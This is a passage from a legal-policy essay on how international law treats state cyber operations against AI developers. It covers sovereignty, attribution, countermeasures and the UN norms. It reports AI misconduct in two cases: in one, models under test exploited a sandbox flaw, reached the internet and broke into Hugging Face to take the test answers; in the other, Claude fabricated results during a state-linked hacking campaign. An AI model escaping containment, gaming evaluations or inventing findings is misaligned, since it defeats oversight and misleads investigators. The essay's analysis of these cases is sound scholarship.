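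Kurosaki argues that weights are different from other secrets. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the background-check records of more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, yet a former head of the CIA and the NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki reasons that those records contained information about American capabilities, whereas a model is itself a capability, so a state that loses its weights loses the capability. That overstates the loss, because the developer still has its copy. The developer's country loses its lead over others and its control over how they use the model. This loss can still be much greater than the loss from a typical stolen file, which would justify treating weights as a special case.

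One compromise would require some harm before an operation violates sovereignty, but less than the Tallinn experts required. The legal scholar Luke Chircop has proposed a threshold of anything more than trivial harm. Kurosaki suggests that a state's decision to put export controls on model weights is at least evidence that losing them is not trivial. Under this approach, stealing a leading model would violate sovereignty, but not every intrusion would be unlawful. However, governments could influence how much protection they receive by deciding what to control, so other states would probably want a more objective test.

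### Whether customary law is changing

Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the view that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty, and that AI may speed this up. Part of this claim is well supported, since most states that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. Terry writes that the United Kingdom's contrary view has had very little official support. When NATO adopted a doctrine in 2020 that treated sovereignty as a rule, the United Kingdom had to add a reservation.

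The evidence that access alone breaks the rule is much weaker. France and the African Union's members, which make up more than a quarter of the world's states, take that view, but the survey of NATO governments found that most would not regard an operation with negligible effects as a violation. They would judge operations causing more than negligible but less than substantial harm case by case, according to scope, scale, impact and severity. ComplexDiscovery reports that 27 of the 32 NATO members had stated a position by early 2026, ten of them only through a joint European Union declaration. The group includes several states with advanced cyber forces, and as a whole it has not adopted the French view.

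Collective statements also make the total number of positions hard to interpret. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts more than 100 states with published positions, but that figure includes every state covered by the African and European declarations. The declarations are evidence of what those states accept as law, but a joint text may hide disagreement about details.

Terry would add China and Russia to the strict camp because both objected to a provision of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that sometimes lets one state access data in another without that state's consent. But the provision concerns criminal investigations, and a government can object to foreign police gathering evidence on its territory without accepting that all remote spying is unlawful. Both countries also have a long record of alleged intrusions into foreign networks.

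Kurosaki answers that breaking a rule does not abolish it. China denied responsibility for the personnel records theft, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, which American and British authorities attributed to its foreign intelligence service. Neither claimed a right to conduct such operations. This is a fair use of the *Nicaragua* judgment, but the denials do not prove much. A state that denies an act, unlike one that cites an exception to a rule, does not necessarily accept the rule and may only be protecting its spies.

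The timing also makes AI less likely to be the cause. France published its position in 2019, and the African Union and Austria published theirs in early 2024, before the United States first put export controls on model weights. Kurosaki names no government that has since lowered its threshold because of AI. The United States, which has the most to protect, opposed creating a group dedicated to international law within the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity.

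The United States could nevertheless close much of the gap without adopting the French rule. Its 2021 statement accepts that remote operations can be unlawful "in certain circumstances", so the government could declare that stealing or corrupting an advanced model's weights is unlawful. American agencies would then have to respect the same limit when they entered Chinese AI developers' networks. The United Kingdom would first have to accept that sovereignty is a binding rule or broaden its definition of intervention to cover theft.

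## Attributing an operation and responding to it

A government that declared the theft of model weights unlawful would still have to show which state had stolen them. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people behind an operation. Legal attribution establishes whether a state is legally responsible for what those people did. Political attribution is a government's public accusation against another state.

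Suppose investigators trace a theft from the example campus to four people in an office in State C. If the four are criminals working for themselves, C may have done nothing wrong. If they are intelligence officers, State B may still say nothing because it is negotiating with C about something else. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report by Chinese and European legal scholars, stress that a public accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures. C must also be legally responsible for an unlawful act.

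### When a state answers for hackers

The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. Most of them reflect customary law.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army's cyber command or an intelligence agency. Article 5 extends this to bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, which could include a security firm that runs part of a country's cyber defence. The state remains responsible in both cases even if the hackers exceed their orders, provided they act in an official capacity.

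Article 8 covers private hackers who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are separate tests. The instructions test is the simplest to apply, but it does not make a state responsible for what private hackers do beyond their instructions. If C hires a gang to copy the campus's weights and the gang decides on its own to wipe the training cluster too, C is responsible for the copying but not the wiping. If C's soldiers did the same, C would be responsible for both.

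Courts disagree about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's actions. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the particular operation. The Yugoslavia tribunal, in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state supports the group and helps to plan or coordinate its activities. Chen and colleagues find that most courts and scholars prefer the stricter test, and that it is too early to say that a looser one applies to cyber operations. The looser test would also not cover many hackers, who often work in groups with little organisation. Under either test, a state does not become responsible merely by giving hackers money, tools or shelter.

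Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an operation afterwards if it acknowledges the operation and adopts it as its own. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that patriotic Russian hackers might in theory have interfered in American elections. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, considers such remarks unlikely to be enough. Benefiting from a theft is not enough either. If a gang stole the campus's weights and later offered them to C's government, C's use of the copy would not by itself make the theft an act of C.

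### The disputed duty to stop operations from a state's territory

Because those tests are hard to meet, some governments rely on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for unlawful acts against others. B would have to show that C knew about the operation and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it, but not that C controlled the hackers.

The eleven UN norms include a voluntary version of this duty. Chatham House reports that most states with published positions on cyberspace regard it as binding, as do the European Union and the African Union in their common positions. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand deny that it is customary law. The American position makes it difficult for the US government to invoke the duty when hackers abroad steal from an American AI developer.

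Even the duty's supporters disagree about whether it applies only when a state knows of an operation or also when the state should have known, and whether it requires the state to prevent operations or only to end them. Prevention matters greatly for model weights, because a gang with a fast connection could finish copying them before B could warn C.

### What B has to prove, and to whom

International law has no single standard of proof for attribution. Courts usually expect the state making a claim to support it, and the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. Outside court, the prevailing view is that a government needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. Acting on reasonable suspicion is much less risky when expelling a diplomat than when disabling a foreign data centre. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than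 absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

An internet address in C is weak evidence by itself, since the intruder may have rented a server there. To find out more, B's investigators may have to break into C's network. If that search was unlawful, the Chinese scholars would not allow B to rely on the evidence. The European scholars would allow it in that case, as long as the attribution is correct, although B would have to answer for its own intrusion. The European view is better suited to operations whose traces lie on the attacker's machines, but it gives states an incentive to hack first and justify it later.

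B does not have to publish what it finds. According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, Australia, France, Germany and others say they have no legal obligation even to announce an attribution. Chen and colleagues found no state whose published position treats disclosing the evidence as a legal duty, though Russia says states should not make public accusations without technical evidence.

Eichensehr (2020) proposes a legal requirement that public accusations include enough evidence for others to check them. Within that limit, a government could still protect some sources. The requirement would be especially useful for AI, because a government accusing a rival may also want to justify export controls or protect its own industry.

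### Why AI developers are harder cases

Investigators can attribute an operation only after someone notices it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original working, so the company might learn of the theft only from its network records or when the copy appears elsewhere. A suspiciously similar foreign model would not prove theft, because a competitor can also imitate a model by training on its answers.

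A corrupted training run can have many innocent causes, including software bugs, faulty chips and poor data. The company would have to find the altered files and connect the changes to an intruder before B could accuse anyone. If the company had kept neither the original data nor a record of who changed it, B might never be able to show that sabotage occurred.

Much of the evidence also belongs to the company, including the access logs, training code and checkpoints. The company may not want to hand these over because they can reveal trade secrets and security failures. If intruders use a commercial AI model to carry out the operation, a second company has the record of their instructions. Two incidents show how much depends on these private records.

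### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

Companies have publicly accused states since 2013, when the security firm Mandiant blamed a Chinese army unit for hacking 141 companies, as *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* recounts. Anthropic accused a state as the developer of the model the intruders were using. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it detected the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

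The report describes the intruders' methods in detail but gives no evidence that they were Chinese or worked for a state. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold it, and its access to the intruders' accounts gave it information few outsiders had. But it could see only how they used its own model, Claude. Other governments therefore have to take the attribution, the report's most important claim, on trust.

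The intruders' methods also weaken two traditional clues to who is behind an operation. The first is custom malware, which can link an operation to a known group. The intruders instead relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which are available to anyone. The second is scale, which is no longer strong evidence of government involvement because a few people could run a large operation by delegating most of the work to Claude. Anthropic warns that groups with less money and experience may now be able to run such campaigns.

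"State-sponsored" is not a legal category, so China might not be legally responsible even if Anthropic was right. The term could describe an intelligence unit or a private group that received only money, and China would be responsible only for the intelligence unit. Claude's autonomy would make little difference, because people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and decided what data to take. If a state had instructed them to do so, it would be as responsible for the operation as if they had typed every command.

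Claude also invented some results, such as login details that did not work. An investigator who relied on an AI agent's notes could therefore overstate what the intruders stole.

### An intrusion that no state ordered

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, stole login details and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company reconstructed the operation from more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model had carried it out.

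Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to restrict their network access, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They then broke in and took the answers from its production database. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model the company had never released.

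Many news reports said the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that the phrase shifts blame away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Their point about OpenAI's responsibility is sound, even though no employee chose Hugging Face as a target. Under international law, OpenAI's conduct was not an act of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and no government appears to have ordered, directed or controlled the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*.

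The answer would probably be different if an army's cyber command had run the same test. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers it unsettled whether a state is responsible for an AI system that acts beyond human control, but argues that existing rules are sufficient. The article's view is more convincing, because a state is already responsible for officers who disobey orders, and it would be odd to excuse it when software it chose to run acts against instructions. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly treats autonomous cyber systems as tools that people use.

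### Lawful responses

B's options depend on whether it can show that C broke international law.

| Response | Must B show a breach? | Must B attribute the operation to a state? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, such as expelling diplomats | No | No | The response must itself be lawful |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Yes | No force; proportionate; reversible as far as possible |
| Necessity | No | No | Only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest |
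| Self-defence | Yes, an armed attack | Disputed | Necessary and proportionate |

Retorsion means responding with unfriendly but lawful acts. B can protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions on the hackers. This is the easiest response because B does not have to settle whether copying weights is unlawful. State A, where the company is incorporated, can do the same even if it has no legal claim of its own.

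As a countermeasure, B might freeze C's state assets or disable servers that C is using for the operation. B must aim to make C comply with its obligations, not to punish it. B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with C's embassies, and it must stop once C complies. Before acting, B must call on C to comply, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases B can skip the notice and the offer, but it must still call on C to comply.

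These conditions fit stolen weights poorly. Suppose C's intelligence service has copied the current model, and B regards the unauthorised access as a breach of sovereignty. The copying is over, but C still owes reparation, and B can take countermeasures to obtain it. To restore the earlier situation, C would have to delete every copy, and B has no reliable way to check that it has done so. C could also owe compensation for lost profits, but a company that still has a working model would find those hard to prove.

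B might prefer to enter C's network and delete the stolen file itself, but its initial demand could prompt C to make another copy first. Deletion is also permanent, though B could argue that C had no right to keep the file.

If B does not regard harmless copying as unlawful, it cannot take countermeasures over the theft. By its own standard, however, it may enter C's network to look for the weights, provided it causes no harm there.

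The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other states accept that countermeasures can apply to cyber operations, while Brazil, China and Cuba are more cautious. Governments rarely announce countermeasures, and they keep many cyber responses secret, so it is hard to tell how often they take countermeasures.

Necessity is more useful when B cannot identify the attacker. If an unknown intruder was about to shut down software that B's emergency hospitals needed, B might be entitled to disable the foreign server involved. B would have to show that no other method would work and that its response would not seriously impair another state's essential interests. It could not rely on necessity if it had contributed to the situation. Kurosaki points out that hidden damage to a model hardly fits the requirement of imminent danger. A completed theft hardly fits it either.

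Self-defence is the only one of these responses that can include force. It requires an armed attack, so it might be available if C burned out accelerators, but not if C stole weights. If private hackers carried out an armed attack, some lawyers would let B use force against them when their host state was unable or unwilling to stop them. Others would require B to show that a state was responsible.

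B could also turn to the UN Security Council or an international court, but neither is likely to help against a powerful state. China and Russia vetoed a 2022 draft resolution on North Korea that described its hacking in detail. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction.

### What a mistaken attribution costs

A countermeasure against the wrong state is unlawful, even if taken in good faith, because an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original breach.

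Suppose a private developer in C runs a test like OpenAI's, and its models break into the example campus. B's investigators find that the attack was very fast, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and came from an address in C, so they blame C's government. On the third day, B disables a state-owned cluster of 10,000 accelerators in C and keeps it offline for three days. The developer then admits that its models were responsible. C's government has lost 720,000 accelerator-hours, worth about $2.2 million at an assumed $3 an hour. B is now the wrongdoer, so it owes compensation and C may be entitled to take countermeasures against it.

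In the Hugging Face case, the attacker was unknown for five days after the first disclosure. A government under pressure to respond quickly could easily act within that time. Automatic retaliation would be even riskier. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that a system that hacks back on its own would have to make complex legal and factual assessments to act lawfully.

A mistaken accusation on its own may not be unlawful, according to Chen and colleagues, but it damages the accuser's credibility. That could matter the next time the accuser asks allies to impose sanctions. Intruders can plant false clues to encourage such mistakes, and a third state might benefit from a dispute between two leading AI powers.

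### Proposals for an independent attribution body

In 2016 Microsoft proposed that an outside body investigate major attacks. According to CyberScoop, it would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and include technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that the company expected governments to be reluctant to give such a body power over politically important findings.

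In April 2017 Microsoft made attribution part of its plan for a Digital Geneva Convention. The company's president called for a public-private group (Smith, 2017). Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* described a non-governmental organisation that would work with government experts but give no government a veto. Other specialists would review its findings before it published them. The organisation would investigate only major attacks on critical infrastructure, the global economy or the core of the internet, and would leave the response to governments.

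Two months later, *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, proposed a similar plan for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium with no government representatives. Davis said including them would be too difficult politically, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. The consortium would recruit members from rival countries so that its findings did not appear to favour one side.

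None of these proposals has produced a body whose findings bind governments. States would have to grant that authority, and many insist that attribution is a national decision. They also want to protect intelligence sources and remain free to stay silent about an ally or trading partner. An organisation that leaves governments out looks more neutral, but it lacks their intelligence and has no power to make them act. The UN's Global Mechanism does not fill this gap, and ICT4Peace (2025), a non-governmental organisation, criticises it for lacking any specific way to hold states to account.

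Microsoft's plan would have only partly covered AI developers. Destroying a campus that ran hospital or banking software might have met its threshold, but copying one company's weights probably would not have. The proposal to pool companies' data is more promising. If AI developers had agreed to check their records against an intruder's activity, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose models were inside its network.

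The main counterargument is that governments no longer need such a body because attribution has improved. Chatham House says public accusations have increased because of better intelligence sharing and cooperation with companies. Yet it found that no state had explicitly linked an accusation to a violation of international law. France and Czechia have cited breaches of UN norms, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, but those norms are voluntary. Governments may avoid alleging legal violations because they fear retaliation, want to use the same methods themselves or disagree about what the law forbids. An independent investigation would not remove any of those reasons.

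This argument is persuasive for operations by well-known groups that intelligence agencies have followed for years. It is weaker for AI developers, because better intelligence sharing cannot help a company that does not know its weights have been copied or its training data altered. Hugging Face did detect its intruder and had thousands of records to study, but it learned the intruder's identity from OpenAI. A government that had ordered the intrusion would have had little reason to come forward.

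## The Digital Geneva Convention and the United Nations norms

Microsoft proposed the attribution body as part of its plan for a Digital Geneva Convention, a peacetime treaty that the company's president, Brad Smith, put forward in February 2017. Smith argues in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) that because private companies build and run most of cyberspace, the targets of state hacking are mostly private property and the first people to respond are usually company employees. Microsoft had taken down 60 internet domains in 49 countries in response to attacks by states.

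In April 2017 Microsoft published three papers, one each on the treaty, an accord among technology companies, and the attribution body. The accord would put into practice what Smith called a neutral "Digital Switzerland", in which companies would protect their customers everywhere and not help any government attack them.

### The treaty's clauses and the example campus

Smith's February text asked governments not to target the private sector at all. That would have covered every part of the example campus, including the 70,000 accelerators that train the next model. Microsoft's April paper, *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace*, is narrower and mainly protects systems whose loss would have serious public consequences. The table applies the paper's ten clauses to the campus, assuming that States B and C have joined the treaty and are at peace.

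| What each state would have to do | Effect on the example campus |
|---|---|
| Not attack systems whose destruction would harm citizens' safety, such as hospitals | Protects machines that run hospital software, but probably not the training cluster |
| Not attack systems whose destruction could damage the global economy or cause major global disruption, such as cloud services | Protects the public model only if enough of the world depends on it |
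| Not hack the accounts or private data of journalists and citizens involved in elections | Protects those people's conversations with the model, but not the weights |
| Not steal companies' intellectual property to give other companies a competitive advantage | Forbids C to copy the weights for its AI industry, but not for its army |
| Not insert or require "backdoors" in mass-market products | Could forbid C to plant a hidden behaviour in a model on public sale |
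| Adopt a clear policy on software flaws that strongly favours reporting them to vendors | Leaves C with fewer secret ways into the network |
| Show restraint in developing cyber weapons, and keep them precise and under control | Makes it less likely that malware aimed elsewhere spreads to the campus |
| Limit the spread of cyber weapons | Forbids C to give its hacking tools to a criminal gang |
| Limit offensive operations to avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure | Restricts operations that would burn out accelerators on a large scale |
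| Help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks | Obliges B to help the company, and discourages C from obstructing repairs |

The clause on intellectual property matters most for model weights, and whether it applies depends on the thief's motive. C's intelligence service could copy the weights to improve its own hacking without breaking the treaty. If it then passed them to a commercial developer, such as a Chinese-style national champion, B would have to show that C stole them for that purpose. That would be difficult because the same weights are useful to both an army and a company.

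The training cluster has little protection under the April text. If C halted it for a week, the company would lose money, but the public would be no less safe and the world economy would barely be affected. Smith's February wording would have prohibited the same operation.

The clause on the spread of cyber weapons could also restrict the company. Microsoft's paper does not define a cyber weapon, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws might count as one. B would then have to control who could obtain the model. A treaty meant to protect technology companies might therefore also regulate their most advanced products as arms.

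### How it differs from the Fourth Geneva Convention

MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* reports that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 binds 196 countries. In wartime, the convention mainly protects civilians in enemy hands or under occupation, and it contains few rules about which objects an army may attack. Microsoft's treaty would apply in peacetime and mainly protect systems and data. If B and C went to war, the campus's owner would have to rely mainly on IHL.

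The proposal also mixes several kinds of law. A DiploFoundation analysis, republished by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, examined six principles in Microsoft's first outline. It classed one as a rule for preventing conflict, three as disarmament measures, and two as applicable in both peace and war. Negotiators would have had to separate these subjects because different UN bodies deal with them.

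Smith compared technology companies to the Red Cross, whose help the Fourth Convention relies on. The comparison is useful in one respect, because states have given the ICRC, a private organisation, a public mandate and could do something similar for companies that repair hacked networks. But Microsoft, unlike the ICRC, sells services to armies. It is one of the four suppliers of the Pentagon's warfighting cloud, so an adversary has little reason to regard it as neutral in the same way.

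### Objections to the treaty

The main objection to the convention is that states want to keep hacking. Sheikh-Khalil notes in *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention* that some governments might refuse to join and extend their lead while others held back. Cheating would also be easy, because a state can hide a team of hackers much more easily than a nuclear plant, and no government would readily let inspectors search its computers.

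Smith replied that rivals had already reached such an agreement. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack, or support hacking, to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, and the G20 endorsed the principle two months later. Later events only partly supported his reply. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the promise. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers it linked to Chinese intelligence and accused China of breaking the promise. The promise also left both governments free to spy for military and political purposes.

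Governments also disagree about what a treaty should cover. Russia and China have long wanted rules on information itself. Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal* (2017) reports that Western states define the problem more narrowly, as attacks on how technology works and on the authenticity of its content. Some experts therefore feared that authoritarian governments would use a treaty to justify censorship. Smith wrote that the treaty should not introduce new limits on content or weaken human rights, but a company cannot control what governments add during negotiations. *Why the Digital Geneva Convention needs more work to protect human rights*, by the digital rights group Access Now, raised the concern that the proposal could undermine protections people already have.

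Others object to a company writing rules for states. Sheikh-Khalil answers that companies often lobby over treaties, as many did over the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and that an idea's origin should not count against it. This is a good answer to the objection about who made the proposal, but Microsoft's interests also affected the proposal's content. The ten treaty clauses place duties on governments, including a duty to report software flaws to vendors, while companies' duties are in a separate, voluntary accord. Neither document would make a vendor legally liable for selling insecure software.

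Finally, critics can point to existing law, including the UN Charter and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The World Economic Forum's *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) argues that existing agreements are too vague, so states can violate accepted norms while other governments have no means to respond. This argument is persuasive for the copying of model weights, because governments still disagree about whether that violates sovereignty, but it is much weaker for an operation that burns out accelerators, which existing law probably forbids already.

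### The Tech Accord and the 2018 Paris Call

Governments did not take up the treaty, but in April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Nokia and SAP, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Amazon, Apple and Google did not sign. By then, Microsoft was describing the treaty as "a long-term goal" in *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord* (2018). Global Partners Digital (2018) links the accord's timing to the failure of UN expert talks on cyber norms in 2017.

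The accord's signatories promise stronger defence, no help with attacks, training for others, and joint action. The promise on attacks is weaker than the one in Microsoft's April 2017 draft, *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace*, under which companies would have refused to help any government attack "any customer anywhere in the world". According to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Signs Accord to Protect People From Cyberattacks* (2018), the signatories promised not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". The word "innocent" lets a company help its government attack targets they both consider guilty.

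Even the stricter draft would have let the example campus keep its military customer, because both versions concern cyberattacks and finding targets for drones is not a cyberattack. A developer that let an army use its model for offensive hacking would find the stricter draft much harder to accept.

In November 2018 President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which governments, companies and civil society groups could sign. One of its nine principles is to prevent the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage, in nearly the same words as the promise the United States and China made to each other. Others cover critical infrastructure, elections and the spread of malicious software. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia have not.

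Neither document is binding, and companies can count ordinary business as compliance. In a paper on the Internet Governance Forum's website, Microsoft lists blocking more than five billion phishing emails in 2018 as work towards the first principle of both. Blocking phishing emails protects customers, but Microsoft would have had good commercial reasons to do it anyway.

### The eleven UN norms

The norms that Microsoft wanted to make binding came from a UN group of government experts. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces them to talks that ended in June 2015. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on all states to follow it. The eleven norms ask states, among other things, to help one another after attacks, report software flaws and avoid harming emergency response teams.

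The most important norm for an AI campus is norm (f), under which states should not conduct or support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in providing services to the public. A 2021 United Nations report by another expert group explains the norms in more detail. It says each state decides which infrastructure in its jurisdiction is critical. It gives energy, healthcare, finance and telecommunications as examples, and adds that leaving a sector off the list does not condone attacks on it.

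Norm (f) applies only to activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so, read literally, it does not restrict operations that the law already permits. If C takes the British view of sovereignty, for example, it could argue that briefly shutting down the campus was lawful and therefore outside the norm.

Norm (i) may be more useful against data poisoning. Under it, states should protect the integrity of the supply chain and prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The norm was written for ordinary software and equipment, but its wording also fits a hidden trigger in a poisoned model.

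### Why norm (f) does not cover copying

Copying a model's weights neither damages the campus nor interrupts its service. The 2021 report explains norm (f) by pointing to the harm caused when vital services stop, including human suffering and damage to the economy. Stealing weights causes a different harm, mainly the loss of a technological lead.

The governments that agreed to the norms also had a reason to leave out spying, since many of them spy on foreign networks. The separate promises on intellectual property avoid that problem by prohibiting only theft for commercial advantage.

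Even if State B has designated the whole campus as critical infrastructure, norm (f) protects its parts differently. Burning out accelerators in either building would be a breach because it is damage. Halting machines with a software command causes no damage, so B would have to show that C had impaired a service to the public. B could show this for the 27,000 accelerators that run the public model, but would struggle to show it for the 70,000 that are training the next one, because nobody outside the company uses that model yet.

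### Whether AI facilities are critical infrastructure

Few countries wrote their designations with AI training in mind. Most designations cover data centres, cloud services or information technology, and they differ in how they would treat the example campus.

| Government | What it has designated | Position of the example campus |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Data centres, since September 2024 | Probably covered as a whole |
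| European Union | Providers of data-centre and cloud services, under the NIS2 directive | Machines for outside customers probably covered; in-house training less likely |
| Australia | Data storage and processing that serves governments or other critical infrastructure | Depends mainly on the customers |
| United States | Information technology, one of 16 sectors confirmed in April 2024 | Possible, but the 2024 list has no separate sector for AI |

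The British designation created the country's first new category of critical infrastructure since 2015. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill that set the threshold for regulating a data centre at one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the site serves only its owner. The example campus would draw about 150 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, well above both thresholds.

The European rules are less favourable to a developer that owns its training site. The preamble to NIS2 excludes a company's own data centre from the term "data centre service" when the company runs it for its own purposes. The directive would cover the site if the developer rented the same machines from a cloud provider. This difference makes sense for a law about services, but a thief would value the two training runs equally.

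These laws mostly impose security duties on the operator, and other states did not agree to them. They matter internationally because the UN norms let each state decide which infrastructure is critical. State B can therefore designate the campus as critical, but State A cannot, even though the company is incorporated there. If A's economy depends on the model, the most it can do is ask B to act.

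Designation could be an easy way to strengthen a developer's protection, since it needs no new treaty. But a state that designates most of its economy weakens the norm, because other governments will not treat every office computer as off limits. B's case would be more convincing if it designated the machines that hospitals and banks rely on and explained why. It could also designate large training sites, but asking other states to protect its future economic strength is harder to justify than asking them to protect patients.

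### The 2025 final report and the Global Mechanism

A UN working group open to all states met from 2021 to 2025 to develop the norms further. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirmed the eleven norms and each state's right to decide which infrastructure is critical. It also named data centres and cloud services among the technologies increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity, without designating them as critical. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the report also calls for securing AI systems and their training data.

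The group did not agree on any new norms. Kastelic records that South Africa and Bangladesh were among the states that wanted the norms to deal with AI, but such proposals did not gain enough support. Delegations spoke about the norms more than 800 times in eleven sessions, and much of the argument was over whether to write new rules or apply the existing ones.

Russia wants a binding treaty, and Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela support its draft. The United States, Germany, Canada and others oppose one. They argue that the real problem is that states do not comply with existing rules. Microsoft might not have expected this division in 2017. Smith's case for binding rules is still reasonable, but the Western governments most likely to share Microsoft's aims now associate a cyber treaty with Russia.

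The Global Mechanism succeeded the working group. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports that it will hold a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years. At the first substantive plenary, in July 2026, Russia again called for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). ICRC lawyers, citing a 2024 resolution on cyber operations in war, urged states to agree on the risks of using civilian data centres for military purposes and on practical ways to protect them.

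AI infrastructure has no dedicated place in the Mechanism. MP-IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, from an Indian defence institute, reports that some states wanted a separate group on critical infrastructure. Negotiators instead combined that subject with incident response and conflict prevention in a single group, which will meet for five days a year. The group's first meeting is due to begin on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism works by consensus, so one government can block a new norm. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that this could produce paralysis.

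### The 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

France sponsored another Paris Call in November 2026, this time on AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) mainly addresses the dangers AI models pose to others and does not cover state attacks on AI developers or the theft of model weights. It asks developers to accept outside evaluation, disclose known risks and be able to shut their models down.

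The nearest provision is a promise to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. If a state stole the example campus's weights, the company could use such a channel to warn other developers about the intruder's methods. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, and the text contains no rule against theft by states. The 2018 Paris Call is more useful to a developer on this point because it condemns commercial theft.

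The declaration also recognises the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. That danger applies to stolen weights too, but the text discusses it in connection with models whose developers chose to publish the weights.

The list of signatories has changed since the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Even if the declaration had prohibited attacks on developers, it would not have included the two states with the most advanced AI industries.

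### Whether states have followed the norms

No UN body checks compliance with the eleven norms. States can fill in a survey or use a checklist, but they report on themselves. Russia, for instance, submitted a review of how its own legislation complied. Kastelic found no state that openly opposes the norms. This shows that governments value the appearance of compliance, but it is little evidence of what their hackers do.

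In July 2022, hackers shut down Albanian government websites and public services in one of the clearest apparent peacetime breaches of the UN norms. Albania blamed Iran and cut diplomatic relations, and the United States said Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Iran denied responsibility. Albania's allies could cite the norm, but it had not prevented the attack, and Iran faced mostly diplomatic protests and sanctions.

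Other conduct undermines the norm without clearly breaking it. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said Chinese state hackers had entered networks in the energy, water and transport sectors to prepare for possible sabotage, and had kept access to some for at least five years. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid. Norm (f) refers to damage and impairment, so an intruder who gains access and waits may not breach it. State C could prepare to disable the example campus in the same way and still say it respected the norm.

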